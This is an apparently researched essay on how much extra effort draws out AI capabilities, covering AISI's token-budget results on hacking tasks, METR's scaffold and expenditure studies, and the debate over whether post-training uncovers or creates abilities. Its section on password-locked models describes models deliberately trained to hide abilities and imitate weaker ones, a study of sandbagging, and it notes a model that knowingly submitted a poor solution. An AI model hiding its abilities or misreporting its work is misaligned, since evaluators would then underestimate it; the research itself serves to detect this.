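If long tasks need more tokens, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a model's time horizon. For example, the task The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best current models' time horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also makes the trend over the past year's models about 60% steeper. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days with the small budget and every 40 to 50 days with the large one.

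Compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute, but a horizon that doubles regularly allows a conversion into time. Going from 2 hours to 14 is a sevenfold increase, and

$$\log_2\left(\frac{14}{2}\right) \approx 2.8$$

doublings. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, and $2.8 \times 4.7 \approx 13$ months. On that estimate, someone who tested only with the small budget would wait about 13 months to see a model do what the best current models can already do with the large one.

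The size of the gap depends heavily on which doubling time is used. AISI's November 2025 estimate of 8 months would make the gap about 22 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, which would make the gap 16 months. The 67 to 91 days that fit the latest models would make it 6 to 8 months. This is the best guide if the recent pace continues, but much of the acceleration comes from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When AISI first reported their results, it could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

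The 14-hour estimate is itself an extrapolation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the task set behind these estimates, in which the longest task takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few humans on those. Even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI wrote then that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The July estimates at 50 million tokens therefore depend heavily on AISI's statistical model. They are good evidence that the budget makes a large difference, but the exact factor of seven is poorly supported.

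The gap also seems to be new. If the two horizons double every 45 days and every 79 days, the midpoints of their ranges, the ratio between them doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, the horizons would have been equal about ten months before the ratio reached seven. This roughly matches AISI's March 2026 post *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports that extra budget rarely changed results until models released around November 2025. Most earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

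Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in 2025, when GPT-5 was new, that using vast amounts of inference compute more effectively might bring forward the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away. He also thought the total elicitation gap had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out much of what was easy to reach. At AISI's doubling times from 2026, the gap on its hacking tasks is a similar 6 to 13 months, though its slower estimate from November 2025 gives 22. Greenblatt had in mind spending as much as human wages or far more, which he expected to make the result somewhat impractical. On hacking tasks, at least, closing a gap of this size has been much cheaper than he expected. AISI's attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while an expert paid $150 an hour would cost $2,100 for 14 hours.

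### What evaluators add to the developer's own work

Token budgets are only one kind of effort. METR, a research non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do without human help, has tried several times to find out how much an outside evaluator can improve a model's performance with better scaffolds and training. Its first study (METR, 2024) used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website or finding facts online. METR compared the base version of GPT-4 with OpenAI's post-trained releases, then added its own improvements to the latest release.

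In a simple scaffold that could only run commands and Python code, the base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release on about 30%. METR put the gain at 26 points, about the same as its best agent's gain from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and vision. In the most elaborate version, the model generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, selected one. Together, these additions raised the score from 30% to 38%, a gain that could be due to chance.

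The result suggested that once a developer had competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders could not easily improve it much. However, METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the developer's contribution may look too large. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it never tried training the agent on examples of people doing the tasks, so its own contribution may look too small. The tasks were also close to the kind OpenAI had already trained for. METR expected that dangerous abilities, which developers have less reason to train, might leave more room for easy gains.

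The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while AISI found newer models still solving new tasks at 100 times that budget. Post-training has also changed so much since GPT-4 that we can infer little about a current model from either the 26 points or the 8.

METR's later measurements mostly find small effects from the scaffold. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. Two of the five models it compared on the old tasks did significantly worse after the move. The estimated horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for OpenAI's o3, and from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o. METR's horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so these losses equal about one month and just under three months of progress, respectively. On METR's newer, larger task set,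 o3's estimate was almost the same on both systems, at 116 and 119 minutes.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the recent improvement in real use to Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models, and faults METR for not testing models inside them. METR had tested earlier versions, and its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests newer ones. It compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions.

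METR did not find Claude Code clearly better than ReAct, or Codex clearly better than Triframe. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, which is a tie. Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse. Arjmandi's comparison of commercial and neutral harnesses also ended in near-ties.

Codex and Claude Code may have given no advantage because the companies designed them for a person who checks the work and replies, and METR's tasks have no such person. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes reached the last step of its plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. The comparison therefore shows that a simple scaffold is enough to measure what these models do alone on software tasks, but it is not good evidence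 about how much Claude Code helps a programmer.

METR also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the horizon barely changed. AISI's results on hacking look different, but McFadyen and colleagues found the same thing on SWE-Bench Pro, where tokens beyond 16 million added almost nothing. AISI's July post reports a gain of about 25% on software benchmarks, but that gain is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, so most of it lies within the budgets that careful evaluators already use. For coding, a competent evaluator with a plain scaffold and several million tokens probably comes close to what these methods can elicit. The large jumps on ARC-AGI-3 came from a task where most of the difficulty was remembering earlier turns, which ordinary scaffolds did badly.

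A score that levels off within a single attempt can also understate what a model can do. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, joelbkr recalls that METR staff expected models to level off quickly on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems. Single attempts did level off, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. RE-Bench shows a model its score as it works, so a scaffold could run many short attempts in turn and keep the best result.

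### Is expensive success worth counting?

Someone could object that a very expensive success makes no practical difference. If a model costs more than a human expert doing the same job, few people will use it, so a test with a modest budget gives a more useful answer.

Whether this applies depends on why the cost is rising. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates two kinds of increase. If a model spends $10 on a task that takes a human one hour and $100 on a task that takes ten, it spends more because there is more work to do, and its cost relative to the human's stays the same. If it spends $100 on the one-hour task to succeed more often, its relative cost rises, and that can't continue for long before the human is cheaper. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 involved the first kind of increase.

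The philosopher Toby Ord replied that, at the task length where each model is most cost-effective, newer models seem to cost more even per hour of human work, which would be a trend of the second kind. Neither Ord nor Greenblatt had firm evidence. Ord drew on METR's cost curves, which come from cutting off long attempts early, and Greenblatt had illustrated his argument with invented data.

Irregular, the security company that partnered with AISI on the March study, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token budget is very small, because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. An evaluator who finds the lowest point knows what an attacker with limited money would spend, but not what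 a wealthy government could achieve.

METR answers the objection by comparing people and models at equal cost. METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note from July 2026, writes $s_A(x)$ for the score that an agent reaches after spending $x$ dollars and $s_H(x)$ for the score that a human reaches. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest amount at which the agent still does at least as well:

$$\sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}.$$

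On most tasks today, agents progress quickly at first and then slow down, while people start slowly but keep improving, so people overtake agents at some level of spending. Beyond that level, money is better spent on people. The spending should include all costs, including experiments, tokens and wages.

A few days earlier, METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) had applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. METR then had agents try to improve on a record from March 2026, when training took under 86 seconds. Six long runs cost more than $10,000 in total, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

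At the top of that range, the agent matched what a human would achieve for $3,000, an improvement of a little over 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. Experiments accounted for most of the cost in most runs, and METR believes a better scaffold would make the same gains cheaper but not much larger. The human figure is very uncertain, but the objection mostly holds on this problem, because spending more on an agent soon became worse value than hiring a person.

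The objection that evaluators spend too much on models mostly fails for hacking tasks, since $10 or even $60 is far below what an expert would charge for a long working day. Many benchmarks give models much less than they give people. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, joelbkr notes that a model spends at most a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. On PaperBench, which asks for replications of research papers, the human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. With equal spending, current models might score considerably higher on both.

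Correctness feedback can also inflate scores, because a model that is told whether each answer is right can keep guessing until it succeeds, and real users rarely have an answer key. McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it, so a large part of the gain depended on the answer key. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where further submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

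The scores without feedback are still on the high side, because they count the best of a model's submissions, and in practice somebody would have to identify which one that was. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small trial suggested that another model could often identify the right submission.

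The oracle condition is reasonably realistic for the hacking tests, because an attacker can see whether a program runs or crashes and whether a break-in has worked. It is less clearly realistic for software development. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from March 2026 in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark. Maintainers also reject many human-written changes, but a model that keeps trying until the tests pass has not necessarily written code that anyone would use.

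The last problem affects AISI's curves directly. Researchers usually draw such a curve from one set of long attempts, so an attempt that succeeds after 2.5 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million. But if the tester had told the model it had only 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million, it might have explored less and submitted something sooner. Greenblatt made this point about METR's curves, and Ord accepted it. METR's note on metrics agrees that cutting off long attempts gives the same results as setting a smaller limit only if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to come next. The note adds that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

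Cutting runs off early understates what a model can do with a small budget, and so exaggerates the gap. AISI's July estimates use success rates from such cut-offs. If a model that used 2.5 million tokens properly had a horizon of 3 hours instead of 2, the increase in horizon would be less than fivefold, and at one doubling every 4.7 months the gap would shrink from 13 months to about 10. To measure the gap properly, an evaluator would run separate attempts at each budget and tell the model its token budget and the scoring method in advance. METR would give the human participants the same information.

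## Does elicitation uncover an ability or create one?

When extra work on a trained model raises its score, the work may have uncovered an ability the model already had or given it a new one. Much of the argument about extraction depends on which happened. A developer who uncovers an ability learns about a risk that already existed, since anyone else who found the right method could have used it, while a developer who creates one has built a more capable system. If nobody can tell the two apart, closing the gap may be the same thing as advancing capability.

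Test scores alone don't show whether training uncovered an ability or created one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can get the same score before training, and that further training can raise the score in both cases. Someone with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with a little data and computing time, but teaching an absent one takes more.

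### What a model can reach

A language model can produce almost any text, because it gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. A useful definition of "already had the ability" must therefore limit the effort allowed to elicit it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited amount of sampling, search and training. Post-training uncovers an ability if it only makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The type of training does not determine which of these happens. Reinforcement learning may only amplify something the model already did occasionally, and fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add something new.

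Uncovering can still look dramatic. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In that case, the ideal result of training is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that used to be right once in 1,000 attempts would now be right about 96% of the time. A model that used to be right once in a billion attempts would still fail almost every time. On a test that allows one attempt, the jump from 0.1% to 96% would look like a new ability, although training only changed how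 often the model gave an answer it could already give.

### An ability hidden on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which abilities are latent in an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiding abilities deliberately. They fine-tuned a model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the ability by training the model further without the password. Since they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered.

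The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a whole program. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

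The recovered ability also carried over to problems outside the new training data. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on examples from one improved performance on the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, though the results varied between subjects on MMLU.

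Carry-over to an untrained task is a useful test of whether training uncovered an existing ability, but only if the task needs knowledge that the training data lacked. Mathematics solutions can't teach a model much about programming, so if training on them improves its programming, this suggests that the model already had the ability. If training on short problems improves performance on longer ones of the same kind, the model may instead have learned a new general skill.

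Recovery failed or fell short in several cases:

- **Weak demonstrations.** Solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model above Llama's own level but often left it far below its level with the password, however many solutions it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for hacking and weapons-related abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
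- **Demonstrations the model could not imitate well.** On explaining faulty code, even correct reference answers left a large gap. The gap nearly closed when the examples came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.
- **Nothing to reward.** Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, and it recovered most of the ability on both coding tasks. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model with 1 billion weights that was very bad at it, because there were too few correct attempts to reinforce.

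Abilities that researchers deliberately lock may be easier to unlock than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the model, so it was probably easy to elicit. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still only a small number. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back because of goals it has developed.

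### How much the training has to supply

Later experiments found similar results in models without passwords. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training between a few thousand and tens of thousands recovered 95%. One hundred parameters seem too few to store a new skill, so at least that part of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had.

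Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a model learns from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer was to it, in bits. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one in eight costs 3 bits, for instance. They then subtract the fully trained model's average cost on new examples and add up the differences:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right].$$

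Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final average loss, and EDL stands for "excess description length". If the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the final average is 0.5, the EDL is 3 bits. A model that learned slowly over 10,000 examples with an average excess of 1 bit would have absorbed 10,000 bits. Random answers give an EDL near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions.

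*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models, on tasks that include arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit it. Donoway and colleagues suggest that one example can be enough because it shows the model which kind of answer is wanted. Without an example, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2".

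One weakness of this test is that a few examples may teach only the format of the answer. Models learn format quickly, and learning it can greatly improve a score, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, so a large total might reflect inefficient training as well as a missing ability.

### What the untrained model can do in many attempts

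If a base model sometimes solves a problem without further training, then the training didn't create the ability to solve it. Researchers check this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is $1 - 8/10 = 20\%$, and pass@5 is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%.

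A trained model can score higher than its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but lower when each gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54% and the base model 10%. With nine, the trained model can't exceed 60%, while the base model reaches $1 - 0.9^9$, or about 61%.

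Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They studied models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method behind most reasoning models. The table shows how training changed one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems and MATH500 contains easier competition problems.

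| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the base and trained models scored nearly the same when given 256 attempts per problem. With more training, the one-attempt scores kept rising but the 256-attempt scores fell, so the model became more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others. On a set of 30 contest problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one coding sample, though, the trained model solved 20 problems, including one that the base model had not.

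Yue and colleagues also tested a model that had been fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The fine-tuned model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned new methods from those solutions. The same test can therefore detect when training creates an ability as well as when it uncovers one.

A model given hundreds of attempts may simply guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved had at least one valid solution, and on the contest problems 5 of 6 did. Their standard was somewhat generous. In one contest solution that they print as correct, the model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the mistakes cancel out and it still reaches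 the right answer, 73. Guessing is very unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program had to pass every test.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar result with a smaller model. They took 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

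Du and colleagues also looked inside another small model to see what a short training run had changed. Most of the change concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around the final answer. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked from 5.0% to 17.5%. Strengthening the same internal signals in the base model, without retraining it, raised the share to 19.2%. In this case, much of the apparent gain in mathematics came from writing answers in a form that the grader could parse.

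### Can reinforcement learning go further?

There is a simple reason why reinforcement learning might be unable to go beyond the base model. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training adjusts the weights according to how each attempt compares with the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the success gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training favours the successful approach. If all eight fail, every value is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then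 learns nothing from exactly the problems that would require a new ability.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trains a model on programming problems that it never solved in any sampled attempt before training. The model first earns partial credit for each test its program passes, and later earns a reward only if the program passes them all. It then suddenly finds the right strategy, and pass@k rises by almost 100 percentage points. By the many-attempts test, training clearly created this ability rather than uncovering it.

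Cai and colleagues find problems that a model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then use reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The two tests give conflicting answers here. Training seems to have created an ability, since the models now solved problems that they had failed 256 times. But the stronger model supplied solutions to only about 60 problems, and needing so few examples is usually a sign that training uncovered an existing ability.

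Longer training may also help create new abilities, but the evidence is mixed. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liu and others reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve, whereas Yue and colleagues saw that range shrink over 450 steps. In Du and colleagues' own longer run, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps, which they call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The training could still have uncovered an existing ability, since a higher one-attempt score doesn't show what the base model would have done with many attempts.

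Much of the remaining dispute concerns whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately almost always failed at problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) got a better result with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solutions with structures absent from training.

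The content of the training data may explain part of the difference. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each problem on its own. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems likewise raised accuracy on three-part ones, from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same problems given many attempts.

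*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates complex abilities by improving the simple steps they consist of. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail every attempt in a test of 256. If training makes each step 95% reliable, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but its ability to do the whole task is, for practical purposes, new.

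There seems to be a limit to how much ability one training run can add. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that controlled everything the models learned from the start. Reinforcement learning produced real gains of up to 42% in pass@128 on tasks slightly harder than those in the first training run. It produced none on tasks that the first run had already covered or that were much too hard. But a developer can repeat the process, as Cai and colleagues did, with each round building on what the last one added.

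Nearly all the models in this dispute are small (1 to 32 billion weights), and many come from the Qwen family. Leading developers use far more reinforcement learning, often on long tasks with tools, which gives a model more chances to find something new. Yue and colleagues themselves name larger-scale training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways past the limit they found. Though their result is good evidence about the short training runs of early 2025, it is weak evidence about today's leading models.

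### What it would cost someone else

The distinction is clearest at the extremes. If a model shows an ability after one example, or a base model succeeds within a few dozen attempts, the ability was already there. If a model fails hundreds of times and then succeeds after extensive training on a stronger model's solutions, the training has added something. Other abilities fall in between, such as those that would appear once in 10,000 attempts, or whose parts the model has but can't reliably combine. Whether these count as latent depends on the budget, and with a larger budget, more of them count as uncovered rather than created. For this middle group, closing the gap is the same as advancing capability.

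Measuring how much effort it takes to elicit an ability is more informative than deciding whether the model already had it. If a model succeeds once in 256 attempts, a success takes about 256 times the effort of one attempt, plus the effort of recognising it. Recognising a success is easy in hacking but not in medicine, so a more reliable model is an advance for patients even if training added no new ability.

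This gives people who favour extraction a strong case when an ability takes little effort to elicit. Leaving it alone does little to keep it from others, at least if they can fine-tune the model or query it many times. The same argument does not justify a large reinforcement learning run merely because the developer calls it elicitation. The developer would need evidence that the run only uncovered an ability, such as the base model's successes over many attempts.

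Critics are right that such a run can itself be capability progress, and that even uncovering an existing ability can make a model much more useful. But they can't assume that an ability is inaccessible because nobody has elicited it. Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models appeared to be poor programmers, and one example was often enough to show that they weren't.

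## Why might extracting capabilities now reduce later surprise?

If an ability takes little effort to bring out, somebody will probably bring it out eventually. Paul Christiano's case for extraction starts from this premise. He argues that an improvement that is coming anyway may do less harm now, while AI systems are fairly weak, than later, when they are close to being dangerous and people have less time to react.

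He made the case in two essays from 2023. In January he defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of post-training that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make the sort they prefer more likely. In July he argued that evaluators should publish more about what AI agents can do. He wrote the July essay at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), a team he had encouraged from the start. He had a stake in the work that both essays defend, though he was open about this and about how rough his numbers were.

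### The argument in steps

Together, the essays rest on four premises:

1. Some ways of improving AI systems are neglected. Once investment arrives, people will find the easy improvements quickly.
2. An improvement that somebody makes now is no longer there to be made later, so faster progress now means slower progress later.
3. Time is worth more when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because safety researchers and governments then get more done.
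4. People who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions, and they go on underestimating them while abilities stay undiscovered.

Christiano concludes that drawing more out of existing models does less harm than it seems to, and may sometimes do more good than harm, but he does not conclude that developers should extract everything they can. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, attributes that stronger position to him and calls it reckless. Christiano answered that he was only saying that slower progress later offsets much of the apparent harm.

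His main example of neglect in 2023 was language model agents, models in scaffolds that let them act over many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he reasoned, a small extra investment could greatly improve what existing models did, and somebody would eventually make it. He called this unused potential "dry tinder". This is a gap in elicitation, and he thought that avoiding RLHF would have left a similar one. People would have underestimated models for longer, so change would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they discovered what the models could do.

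He applies the same reasoning to hardware. If AI companies buy all the available chips this year, they can train much bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and the one after that for new factories. He would also prefer that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because scaling up tenfold from there would cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion.

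### What a day is worth

Suppose that work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day now. Christiano guessed that slower progress later would give back about half a day, which is the claw-back. For technical safety research, he guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now. If $r$ is the number of days regained and each is worth $v$ present days, the net effect is

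$$rv - 1.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $v = 2$, this is zero, so speeding up neither helps nor harms. Christiano thought any value of $r$ from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable. The table gives the net effect in present days across that range.

| Days regained ($r$) | $v = 1$ | $v = 2$ | $v = 4$ | $v = 10$ | $v$ needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | none is enough |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 4 |
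| 0.5 (central guess) | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +2 | +6.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 | +8 | 1.11 |

His writing also gives some support for the higher values of $v$. He thought that one extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Two doublings give $v = 4$. He also thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average difference was smaller.

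Speeding up helps whenever $r$ is greater than $1/v$. Christiano's central guess has $r$ equal to $1/v$, so a modest change in either number determines whether speeding up helps or harms. At $v = 2$, his range for $r$ gives net effects from losing a whole day to gaining most of one. If no time comes back, speeding up is harmful no matter how valuable later time is.

### Does the time really come back?

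In the simplest case, $r$ is the chance that someone else would have made the same improvement before dangerous systems arrived. If someone would have, those systems arrive when they would have anyway, and the whole day is recovered. Otherwise, they arrive a day early. The claw-back shrinks, and can become negative, if the improvement also attracts money and talent that speed up everything else.

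Christiano points out that $r$ must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings dangerous systems exactly a day closer. He expects $r$ to be positive for neglected work and negative where investment is already high. He put it above zero for software and well below zero for computing hardware. The argument can therefore support work on a neglected kind of progress, but not faster progress in general.

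There is little direct evidence about the size of $r$. In a 2023 reply to Christiano, a researcher at AI Impacts described preliminary, unpublished work that compared two simple models of technological progress. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so an early advance makes no difference to what comes later ($r = 1$). In the other, advances arrive at random and each multiplies what came before, so a large advance brings every later milestone closer ($r = 0$). Historical data from AI and other technologies looked more like $r = 0$, because progress continued at about the same proportional rate after a large advance.

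The researcher warned that the dataset was small and the statistics were not rigorous. Most of the technologies were also growing exponentially, so they could not show what happens when easy improvements run out. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right, and favoured a third model in which advances come from a limited stock, which would put $r$ between the two extremes. The work is a reason to take the lower half of Christiano's range seriously, but it doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

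The arithmetic also treats $r$ and $v$ as independent, even though they are related. If someone else would have made an improvement within three months, the lost time is almost certain to come back, but at a point when a day is worth little more than it is now. With $r = 0.9$ and $v = 1.1$, the net effect is about zero. Making an improvement now clearly helps only if it would otherwise be neglected for a long time and then found shortly before systems become dangerous.

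Christiano's own examples don't fit this pattern well. He notes that people independently discovered step-by-step prompting several times within two months of GPT-3's release. He also thinks RLHF is an obvious idea with no long lead time, so neglecting it is an especially poor way to slow AI down. These examples suggest a high $r$, but also that much of the regained time would have come back early. However, AI now changes so quickly that a day even a year from now could be worth considerably more than a day today.

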